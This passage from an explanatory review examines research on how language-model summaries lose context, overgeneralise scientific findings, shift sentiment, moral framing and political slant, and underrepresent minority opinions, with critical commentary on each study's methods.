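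Lee and colleagues took the summaries that had flipped a verdict and added back some of the omitted facts. For the filings, adding context facts restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16 to 19%. For the calls, the figures were 33% with context facts and 19 to 27% with the others. Missing context is therefore one cause of the flips but not the only one, because most of the verdicts stayed flipped after the context was restored.

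Giving a summary more space reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. The calls were shorter than the filings, so the same number of bullet points could hold more of each call, and the call summaries kept most of the context. The researchers also varied the length from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents. As the summaries grew, the mean distance fell, most clearly between 20 and 40 points, but it levelled off above what rereading alone produces. The share of flipped decisions also stayed well above the rereading level, even at 40 points. This test used one model to summarise and one to decide, so the effect of length could differ for other models.

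Keeping the source's own words gave no protection against flipped decisions when the documents were cut to 4% of their length. With LLMLingua, which deletes words that a small language model scores as uninformative, decisions flipped for 49.8% of the filings and 59.7% of the calls.

The verdict also depended on which model wrote the summary. Across four models, summaries from any two led to the same verdict for only 75% of the documents on average. Some models tended to push verdicts towards bearish and others towards bullish. A person who reads only one model's summary cannot detect this bias.

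Models made all these decisions, and human investors might notice gaps or ask for the full report. A flipped decision is also not necessarily a mistake, because the verdict on the full document may have been wrong. Another result, however, suggests that the losses do matter. In a commercial forecasting product, the researchers measured how well predictions based on each kind of text correlated with real share returns in the next quarter. The correlation for their own, more careful method was 8.3% higher than for full documents and 23.8% higher than for ordinary summaries, which puts ordinary summaries about 12.5% below full documents. The researchers do not name the product, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. The main results also come from a small summariser, and a larger model might keep more of the context.

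### Conclusions that grow broader

Scientific writing often limits its claims less visibly than the Mill Street letter does, with a past tense, a dose or a description of the patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether such limits survive. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

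- generics, which describe a whole category without saying how many of its members are meant, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- findings in the present tense, which seem to hold here and now and not just for the sample;
- recommendations, which tell readers what to do.

The abstract of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the dose, the period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

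Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the task in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
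|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

When the models changed the scope of a conclusion, they usually broadened it. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed two, and DeepSeek broadened 29 and narrowed three. Because these errors don't cancel out as careless ones might, reading more summaries would only strengthen the impression that findings apply more widely than their authors claimed.

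Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than the counts. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a broad conclusion are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the original abstracts and 0.89/0.11 = 8.1 for LLaMA 3.3 with the simple prompt. The odds ratio is about 32, although the proportion of broad conclusions rose by a factor of only about four and a half. The study's own figure for LLaMA 3.3 is 39, from a statistical model that adjusts for the prompts and settings.

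Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. The odds rose by a factor of 1.90 overall (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like "don't think of a pink elephant", which makes people think of one, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a model asked to be accurate may write more. Summaries were counted if they contained even one broad conclusion, so longer ones were more likely to be counted, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

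The study recommends Claude for summarising science because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained broad conclusions 40 times, compared with 20 for the medical abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries contained them 41 times, which was just enough to make the difference statistically significant. The two models performed almost identically, so it would be a mistake to treat one as safe and the other as biased.

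The human comparison used expert summaries of the 100 full articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing one. These experts know the field and write for colleagues, so a university press office might have done less well.

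Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are slight. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their counts include harmless changes of tense as well as losses like those in the dulaglutide summary. They accept that some generalising is necessary for the public to learn anything from research.

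Newer models overgeneralised more than older ones in most of these comparisons, but the study covers no models released after March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last summaries. They suspect that training is part of the cause. Developers adjust models according to people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. If so, models would also overgeneralise when summarising opinion articles and consultation replies, which the study did not test. In those texts, phrases such as "probably" and "in large cities" limit a claim as a dose or a time limit does.

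### Late passages and changes of tone

An author may also put the most important reason at the end, as the writer of the Mill Street letter does with the moral reason. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, checked whether models favour the beginning. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. They divided each source into three equal parts and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first part was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle.

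They also had GPT-4o-mini label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted how often the label changed. The first version of the study covered four models. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3 and Gemma 3 after a reviewer asked why they had left them out:

| Model | Reviews: label changed | Interviews: label changed | Reviews: leaned to the opening | Interviews: leaned to the opening |
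|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports that, on average across all six models, the label changed in 26.42% of cases and the summary leaned towards the opening in 10.12%. Gemma 3, the largest of the open models tested, leaned towards the opening more than any other model, so size alone does not prevent the problem. All six models are old or small by current standards, and the study did not include newer ones.

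The evidence of a position effect is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's review summaries had an average similarity of 0.848 to the first part of the review, 0.826 to the middle and 0.825 to the end, which is a small difference. If a text opens with its main claim, a good summary should also resemble the opening. Alessa and colleagues replied to their reviewers that all parts of a review or interview should be relevant. The area chair, who weighs the reviewers' verdicts, accepted the point about sentiment in reviews but did not accept that all parts of an interview deserve equal treatment, because that would make summarising pointless.

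One of the study's own results casts further doubt on the measure. When the researchers had Llama 3 8B summarise each third of a review separately, at nearly equal length, and then joined the pieces, the proportion of summaries that counted as leaning towards the opening rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. This method gives the middle and the end their share of the space, so the score must reflect something besides neglect of later passages. A cleaner test would move the same sentence from the beginning of a text to the end and compare how often summaries keep it.

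The sentiment results are easier to interpret, but sentiment is a coarser measure than moral judgement, which a summary can lose without any change in the sentiment label. Complete reversals were rare. Among the first four models, at most 2.2% of reviews went from negative to positive, and at most 1.8% went the other way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6 to 7% of the reviews for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3 mini, so the models tended to mute shoppers' enthusiasm. In the interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions, so some interviews became milder and others more negative.

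A summary can change a review's sentiment label and still report the reviewer's decision correctly. In one review, a customer praises a Samsung tablet for its price, apps and light weight, complains about its storage, connection, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists several of the complaints and reports the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary is enough for readers who only want to know what the customer decided, but those who want the reasons on both sides don't learn about the low price and light weight, which might matter to someone who needs little storage.

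### What people buy and remember

A product review is a practical argument, with reasons for and against buying something. Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone in the summary affects what readers would do. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or model summaries of those reviews (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*).

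The paper's abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%. In relative terms, readers of the summaries were about 60% more likely to choose the product.

The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. Among the first four models, such reversals occurred in at most about one review in 50. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of summaries that get the tone badly wrong, and ordinary summaries should not be expected to produce a 32-point jump. It also measured what people said they would do, and they spent no money.

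ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, and that only one of the two reviews had a summary with a more positive tone. If so, people with no preference would have picked each product half the time, which is close to the 52% for readers of the original reviews. The more positive summary would then have shifted purchases from one product to the other, which does not show that people would buy more overall.

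Shoppers usually see a summary next to the reviews it is based on. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered, randomised experiment with 278 people, using the AI summaries on Amazon's product pages. Both summaries and customer reviews changed people's opinions of a product, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The order of presentation mattered most. Whatever people read first anchored their judgement, and only customer reviews could shift a judgement they had already formed.

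A summary at the top of a page forms the first impression, and many people may never scroll down to the reviews that could correct it. Participants in the experiment said they preferred customer reviews, yet they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Telling readers to be sceptical may therefore achieve little, since people who think they have discounted a summary may still be relying on it. The experiment concerned products, and people who already hold firm political or moral views might be less influenced by what they read first.

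Summaries can also change what people believe they saw. Sim, Eiger and Kohno, in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), asked people about an animated video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. The National reports that 83.6% of those who read a summary with accurate information answered correctly, but only 44.8% of those who read a misleading one did. The researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini, and across all models and prompts the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details on average. The gap of almost 39 points between the two groups combines any help from the accurate summary with any harm from the misleading one.

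A model has to recognise what happens in a video before it can summarise it, and The National reports that the models were particularly inaccurate on the accident video. The omission rate therefore cannot be applied to written arguments, which a model receives as words. The effect on memory is more likely to apply to them, because it depends on what people read afterwards and not on how the errors arose. Someone who reads an opinion article in the morning and a faulty summary of it in the evening may well remember the summary's version of the author's claim.

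Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes a study that supports this, in which dishonest summaries or chatbots planted false memories of a story people had read. According to Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted in the column, people given misleading summaries or chats also remembered less of the real story and were less confident about the details they remembered correctly. Those summaries were deliberately dishonest, whereas the losses in the science and finance studies were accidental and subtler. A missing caveat may affect memory less than an invented event does.

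Much of the wider evidence about AI and the news concerns tasks other than summarising a given article. An October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, for example, tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. To answer such questions, an assistant has to find and choose its material as well as condense it, so the error rate for those answers does not measure how often a model misreports an article it has been given.

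## Do summaries keep the moral judgements of the source?

The Mill Street letter states its moral reason in a separate sentence, which a summariser can easily find. News reports more often express moral judgements through single words or quotations, which a summary can tone down without getting any fact wrong.

### Moral foundations and moral words

Researchers who study moral language in the news often use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five innate foundations. Each has a positive and a negative side, which gives ten categories: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. In the Mill Street letter, "endangers" falls under harm and "betrays" falls under betrayal. A summary that mentions only the danger to children keeps a moral reason but loses the accusation against the council.

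A word's category does not show its role in the argument. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralising passages in several kinds of text, counts a passage as a moralisation only if it contains a moral value, an explicit or implied demand, and an argumentative link between them. In the letter, the value is children's safety, the demand is the closure, and the link is the claim that it is wrong to endanger children to save adults time. The summary "The author wants the street closed and cares about children's safety" keeps the value and the demand but omits the link, so readers have to guess it.

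*EMONA* (2024) introduced the collection of 400 news articles that Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah used for their experiment on moral framing. Earlier collections mostly gave one moral label to a whole social media post. For EMONA, annotators labelled individual events, meaning things that happen or that people do, and assigned each morally charged event to one of the ten categories. About 54% of the sentences contain at least one such event. The collection was meant for research on media bias, but researchers can also use its labels to check which moral words survive in a summary.

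### Five ways to ask for a summary

Liscio and colleagues set aside 60 of the articles for testing, chosen to reflect the mix of sources, topics and political leanings. They had three models summarise each article in at most 200 words: Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They compared five prompts:

- Plain asks only for a summary.
- Direct asks the model to preserve the author's moral framing.
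- Chain-of-Thought asks the model to list the morally framed words first, then write a summary that keeps as many of them as possible.
- Oracle supplies the words that EMONA's annotators marked. It would be impractical in normal use, because people would have to label every article first.
- Class supplies a list from a classifier, a smaller Llama model that the researchers trained on the other 340 articles.

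The classifier's F1 score for finding the marked words was only 47.2 out of 100, but the models' own lists under Chain-of-Thought scored just 22 to 24.

The study introduced two automatic measures of moral content. Moral Count is the number of marked words from the article that reappear in the summary, with different forms of a word treated as the same. Moral Divergence compares the mix of moral categories in the two texts. Let *pₖ* be the share of the article's moral labels in category *k* and *qₖ* the share in the summary. Moral Divergence uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose standard form is

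JSD = ½ Σ*ₖ* *pₖ* log₂(*pₖ*/*mₖ*) + ½ Σ*ₖ* *qₖ* log₂(*qₖ*/*mₖ*), where *mₖ* = (*pₖ* + *qₖ*)/2.

A category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no category. Suppose half of a letter's moral words express harm and half express betrayal, but the summary keeps only the words of harm. Then *p* = (0.5, 0.5), *q* = (1, 0) and *m* = (0.75, 0.25). The first sum is about 0.21 and the second about 0.42, so the divergence is about 0.31.

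Both measures can miss changes in moral content. "The author denies that the council betrays children" keeps the word "betrays" but reverses the accusation. A summary with one harm word and one betrayal word has a divergence of 0 from an article with 20 of each, because the proportions are the same.

Llama 3 70B did best on the general quality measures, so the researchers used its summaries for the human ratings:

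| Prompt | Marked words kept (of about 19) | Moral Divergence | Crowd rating (1 to 5) | Expert rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 0.26 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 0.24 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 7.31 | 0.23 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Oracle | 10.02 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Class | 8.75 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

Summaries from the plain prompt kept fewer than a third of the marked words, and the classifier's list raised this to nearly half. Part of the gain came from length, since the Class summaries averaged 174 words and the Plain ones 153, but the Class summaries still kept about a third more marked words per 100 words. The prompts ranked in the same order on both measures with the other two models.

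Keeping moral words lowered scores only slightly on the standard tests of faithfulness. With Llama 3 70B, Plain scored 3.76 on QAFactEval and 0.39 on SummaC, while Class scored 3.70 and 0.37. Direct scored lowest on both tests, with 3.45 and 0.35.

### What the raters noticed

The crowd ratings came from 62 people in the United States. Each read two articles, highlighted every passage that seemed morally framed, and rated how clearly each passage came through in the five summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people rated each article, and they highlighted 6.6 passages on average. A score near 5 was unrealistic because a short summary has to drop some of the passages.

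The gain from Plain to Class was 0.25 points, about 6% of the scale's range. If the prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). But there were ten pairs of prompts to compare, and a strict correction for that lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.005, which the result narrowly misses.

The automatic scores did not correlate significantly with the crowd ratings across articles. Oracle kept more marked words than Class but was not rated higher. Among people who highlighted only one to three passages, Oracle scored worst. Liscio and colleagues suspect that its long lists, with a median of 21.5 words, crowded out the article's main points. Counting marked words is therefore a poor substitute for asking readers, although passages whose marked words were kept scored higher than average.

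The research team recruited the eight experts, who worked in media and communication and related fields, through its own network. Each expert read three articles and rated all five summaries of each, so the experts covered only 24 articles. Their ratings rose by 1.13 points from Plain to Class, a much larger gain than the crowd's, and the p-value of 0.002 passes the strict threshold. Their ratings did not differ significantly among the four prompts other than Plain, so the study does not show that they preferred the classifier's list to a simple request for moral framing.

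Plain also differed in its hidden instructions, which described the model only as a news summariser, while those for the other four prompts also called it "a moral expert". That label may account for part of the gain over Plain, but it cannot explain why the crowd rated Class above Direct, since both included it.

### Moral judgements the article never made

The crowd's task also missed any moral judgements that a summary added, because people rated only passages they had found in the article. The experts could object to additions, and did so when explaining why they had rated one summary above another. One objection was that a summary called a development a blow for the Trump campaign when the article did not.

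The researchers sorted these explanations into categories. The table shows the share of the comments on each prompt that complained of lost or added moral framing:

| Prompt | Moral framing lost | Moral framing added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.9% | 2.6% |
| Direct | 34.7% | 14.3% |
| Chain-of-Thought | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| Oracle | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| Class | 2.4% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of comments, not of summaries, and they imply only 36 to 49 comments per prompt. Still, the difference between 11 complaints about additions under Chain-of-Thought and one under Plain is large. Asking for moral framing in general terms seems to make the model add some of its own.

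Liscio and colleagues attribute the additions to a lack of guidance, which lets a model project its own moral biases onto neutral passages. The results for Oracle count against this explanation, because it gave the model the most accurate list of charged words, yet six of the 36 comments about it complained of additions and 15 complained of losses. A model that has to fit in about 20 charged words may attach them to the wrong events, but the study did not test this.

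GPT-4o also moralises more than people do when a task calls for it. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories, using a standard list of ten basic human values. With GPT-4o as the judge, 35.9% of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of GPT-4o's. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Gemini found values in far more of the human morals, but the difference between people and GPT-4o was in the same direction with both judges. Drawing a moral is a different task from summarising, so GPT-4o may or may not show this tendency when prompted for a summary.

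Quoting the source is one way to keep a judgement without adding to it. In the test articles, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the marked words. Summaries written with Class averaged 3.4 quotations, compared with 1.2 for Plain. A quotation helps only if its words and speaker are right. *Fair or Framed?* (2025) had seven models write news articles from sets of opinions and found that the models reversed the speaker's position in 33 to 38% of quotations, despite instructions not to distort them. Writing a new article leaves more room for invention than summarising an existing one, but the result is still a good reason to check every quotation against the source.

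### Measuring frames without the article

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied framing of every kind. They counted a summary as framed if it presented events through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using evaluative words or stressing one aspect. One human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's version describes the country as hit by a "growing scandal" over meat products.

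The collection contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems. Three models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert also labelled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the models' vote and the expert labels was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

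The experts accepted 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels and judged 16.3% of the "not framed" summaries to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the jury's counts. If the jury labels a share *f* of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

0.778*f* + 0.163(1 − *f*) = 0.163 + 0.615*f*.

A corrected rate therefore always lies between 16.3% and 77.8%, and the correction shrinks the gap between two systems to about three-fifths of its size in the jury's own counts.

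Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often had higher rates than the human-written summaries. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate for political news (about 53%), and many exceeded it for health and science (31%). Small models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were so poor that no interpretation was recognisable. Training a model on the BBC summaries lowered its rate by between 8 and 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). All 27 systems are old by current standards.

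The comparison with human writers assumes that the correction suits human-written summaries, which is untested because all 320 expert labels are for model-written ones. More importantly, the human baseline consists of journalists' opening sentences, and Pastorino and Moosavi did not measure the framing of the articles themselves. If the BBC article called the meat sales a scandal, a summary that keeps this framing is faithful, and a neutral one leaves out the article's judgement. Their rates therefore don't separate framing that the models added from framing that was already in the article.

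### Political slant

Research on political slant has a similar problem with baselines. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, gathered 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2, wrote a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of each article. The researchers then tested how well a classifier could tell these apart and defined a Polarization Index,

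*P* = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral),

where diff is the classifier's success at separating two sets of summaries. If it separated Democratic from neutral summaries 80% of the time and Republican from neutral ones 84% of the time, *P* would be −4 points. A negative value means that the neutral summaries resemble the Democratic ones more closely.

The average was negative on all five topics, from −2.05 points for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns, and the largest single value was −9.49. These gaps are small and have more than one possible explanation. A model that exaggerates when it imitates Republicans would produce a negative index even if its neutral summaries were balanced. So would a set of articles that leaned towards the Democrats, because a faithful summary would lean the same way. The study's example is more persuasive than its index. A model asked for a neutral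 summary of an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at New Mexico schools concluded that the incidents showed an urgent need for stricter gun laws.

Changing one detail of the source avoids some of these difficulties. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and summarised both versions. The summaries differed consistently, for example by giving Trump less emphasis in the same article. The source's slant cannot explain the difference, because the rest of the text stayed the same. However, real facts that some summarisers had learned about each man may have affected the output. The systems tested predate current models.

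In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label each article and its summary as left, centre or right. The two labels differed for more than half of the summaries by six systems, including GPT-3.5, and for 57 to 61% of the human-written reference summaries in two standard collections. Perhaps human summarisers do shift the slant that often, but the classifier may also be less accurate on short texts, such as one-sentence reference summaries.

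Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, ran a similar test on nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The models summarised 1,000 articles, split equally between left, centre and right, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries. When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, only about 38 to 44% of the summaries received the same label as the article, and most of the rest were labelled centre. Random labels would match about 33% of the time.

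The study interprets this as a drift towards the centre and suggests that safety training may cause it. But the models also had trouble identifying the slant of full articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the nine at this, identified a full article's label only 48% of the time. If the judge can't detect the slant of an article, its failure to detect one in the summary is weak evidence that the summary removed it. Some of the models could produce a slant on request. When told to lean right, Grok 4 did so recognisably in 83% of cases and GPT-5 in 61%, but the four smaller open models did so in 17% or fewer.

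### Milder than the article

A recent audit tested the summary buttons and default prompts that ordinary readers have in their browsers. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in February and March 2026. They used Microsoft Edge (with Copilot), Perplexity Comet and Google Chrome (with Gemini). GPT-5.2 labelled the slant and anger in each article and summary, and a smaller classifier labelled personal tone, which includes the author's opinions and human-interest details:

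| Share of texts labelled as | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Having a personal tone | 22.0% | 13.1% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Left-leaning | 21.2% | 15.8% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Right-leaning | 18.0% | 9.4% | 17.9% | 15.5% |

All three browsers' summaries were much less angry than the articles, and the browsers added anger to only 2.3% of the articles that had none. The change in slant varied much more between browsers. Comet made 19% of right-leaning articles more neutral, but the total share of right-leaning texts hardly changed, because some neutral articles gained a slant. Edge roughly halved that share.

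A summary can lose the source's anger and still keep its moral judgement. For example, "The author accuses the council of betraying children" calmly reports the full accusation. The audit therefore cannot show how often judgements disappeared. The labels are also imperfect, as GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on anger in 80% of a small sample. Without human-written summaries for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the drop is typical of any short, factual text. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the milder version has a drawback, because a journalist's tone and word choice can convey how important or urgent an event is.

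The browsers softened some opinions more than others. On average, their summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading a sample, the researchers concluded that praise often depends on emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary, while hostility often consists of substantive criticism, which has to be included. Articles hostile to Republicans were also more likely to consist entirely of criticism.

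That accounts for part of the imbalance, but Edge seems to have added to it. Comet wrote that an author argued it was misleading to blame Trump, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether he was responsible and argued that the criticism oversimplified key facts. Edge's version weakens both the author's claim and the tone. Edge also introduced its summaries as "neutral" for 6.6% of the pro-Republican articles, compared with 1.9% of the pro-Democratic ones.

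Summaries can also be harsher than their source. Summaries of some neutral articles were fearful or negative because they kept the criticism and dropped the context that softened it. One MSNBC article discussed a promised government payment over 20 paragraphs and quoted both sides, but its summaries opened by stating bluntly that the payment would almost certainly never arrive.

Summaries may also attribute moral judgements to the wrong speaker. GPT-5.5 classified 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary as supported by the article and 2.5% as contradicted by it. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, about 50 misattributed something, often by merging what two people had said. If a minister calls a policy cruel and a bishop calls it expensive, "the minister and the bishop called it cruel and expensive" attributes to each a judgement that only the other made.

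The audit found muted summaries and *Frame In, Frame Out* found heavily framed ones, but they used different baselines. A summary can be milder than an angry article and still contain more interpretation than a plain opening sentence by a BBC journalist. The two studies also used different models and instructions.

### When the source is prejudiced

The argument for keeping the author's moral framing is that a summary should be faithful to its source. Liu, Feng and colleagues argue that a good summary preserves the author's perspective and that making every summary neutral misinforms readers about what the author thinks. The objection is that this also preserves the prejudices of some authors. If an article describes migrants as a contamination, a system built to keep moral words will select the most demeaning ones and concentrate them in a much shorter text.

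Liscio and colleagues accept that their method could reinforce stereotypes and disturb or polarise readers. They also note that the model's choice of words reflects the moral values in its training data, which come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A model may therefore miss moral language that matters elsewhere. As a remedy, they propose showing readers two summaries, one that keeps the framing and one that neutralises it, so that the difference is visible.

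They did not test this on readers. Two summaries take longer to read than one, and many people would probably stop after the first. In the experiment with Amazon's product summaries, whatever people read first anchored their judgement, so the order of the two versions could matter as much as their content. Readers may also assume the neutral version is the objective one, even though summaries labelled neutral can be slanted.

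A single summary can partly achieve the same through attribution, but this does not raise its Moral Count score. "The author calls the migrants a contamination" and "the contamination continues" score the same for keeping the word "contamination", although only the second presents the prejudice as the summariser's own.

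## Whose views go missing when many are summarised together?

Suppose a council asks residents about closing Mill Street and receives 1,000 replies. Of these, 620 support the closure, nearly all because of the danger to children, and 370 oppose it because of the detour. The other ten come from staff at a care home, who point out that ambulances can reach the home only by Mill Street. A language model might write: "Most respondents supported the closure, citing children's safety. Some raised concerns about journey times."

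Both sentences are true, and an entailment check would probably pass them. But "some" stands for 370 people, and "raised concerns" makes their opposition sound like a request for adjustments. The sentences also leave out the care home, although ambulance access may be the one point the council didn't already know about. "Respondents want a street that is safe for children and convenient for drivers" might also be true of nearly everyone, but it hides that two camps want opposite things.

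Lack of space makes such losses likely. If each view gets space in proportion to its number of supporters, the ten care-home staff would get one word in a 100-word summary.

### Disagreement reported as agreement

If five critics love a film's script and five hate it, the summary "critics found the script average" reports an opinion none of them holds. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this problem in film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the reviews and found that critics took opposite views of at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, in about 40% of the films. In 366 films, more than half of the critics disagreed about an aspect.

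Aghaebe and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Qwen-14B could produce summaries that reflected the disagreement between conflicting reviews when left to combine the reviews themselves. The same methods worked much worse with smaller or differently trained models. Models can therefore avoid smoothing over disagreement, but a method that works with one model may fail with another.

### Two kinds of minority

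*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests whether summaries represent minority opinions less well than others. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. DeliberationJudge, a small model the researchers had trained on human ratings, then scored how well the summary represented each opinion.

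They defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted only those who answered yes. Respondents had to guess what others thought, so this measures whether they felt outnumbered.

Their other definition picks out opinions that are unusual in meaning. The researchers turned each opinion into an embedding and calculated its Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion and around its 20 nearest neighbours:

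LOF = average density around the neighbours / density around the opinion.

An opinion's density is high when its nearest neighbours are close to it. If the neighbours have an average density of 3 and the opinion has a density of 1.5, its LOF is 2, which suggests that it is unusual. The researchers treated the 10% of opinions with the highest LOF as outliers. On tariffs, they did this separately for people with positive, negative and neutral views, and on AI they first sorted the opinions into eight topics.

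The table shows how much lower the minority's average representativeness score was:

| Group | Tariffs | How AI changed life |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view differed from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions that were outliers in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Random groups of the same size as the outlier groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the gaps. The researchers also looked for outliers among the original 300 opinions on each of their ten questions. The average gap there was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

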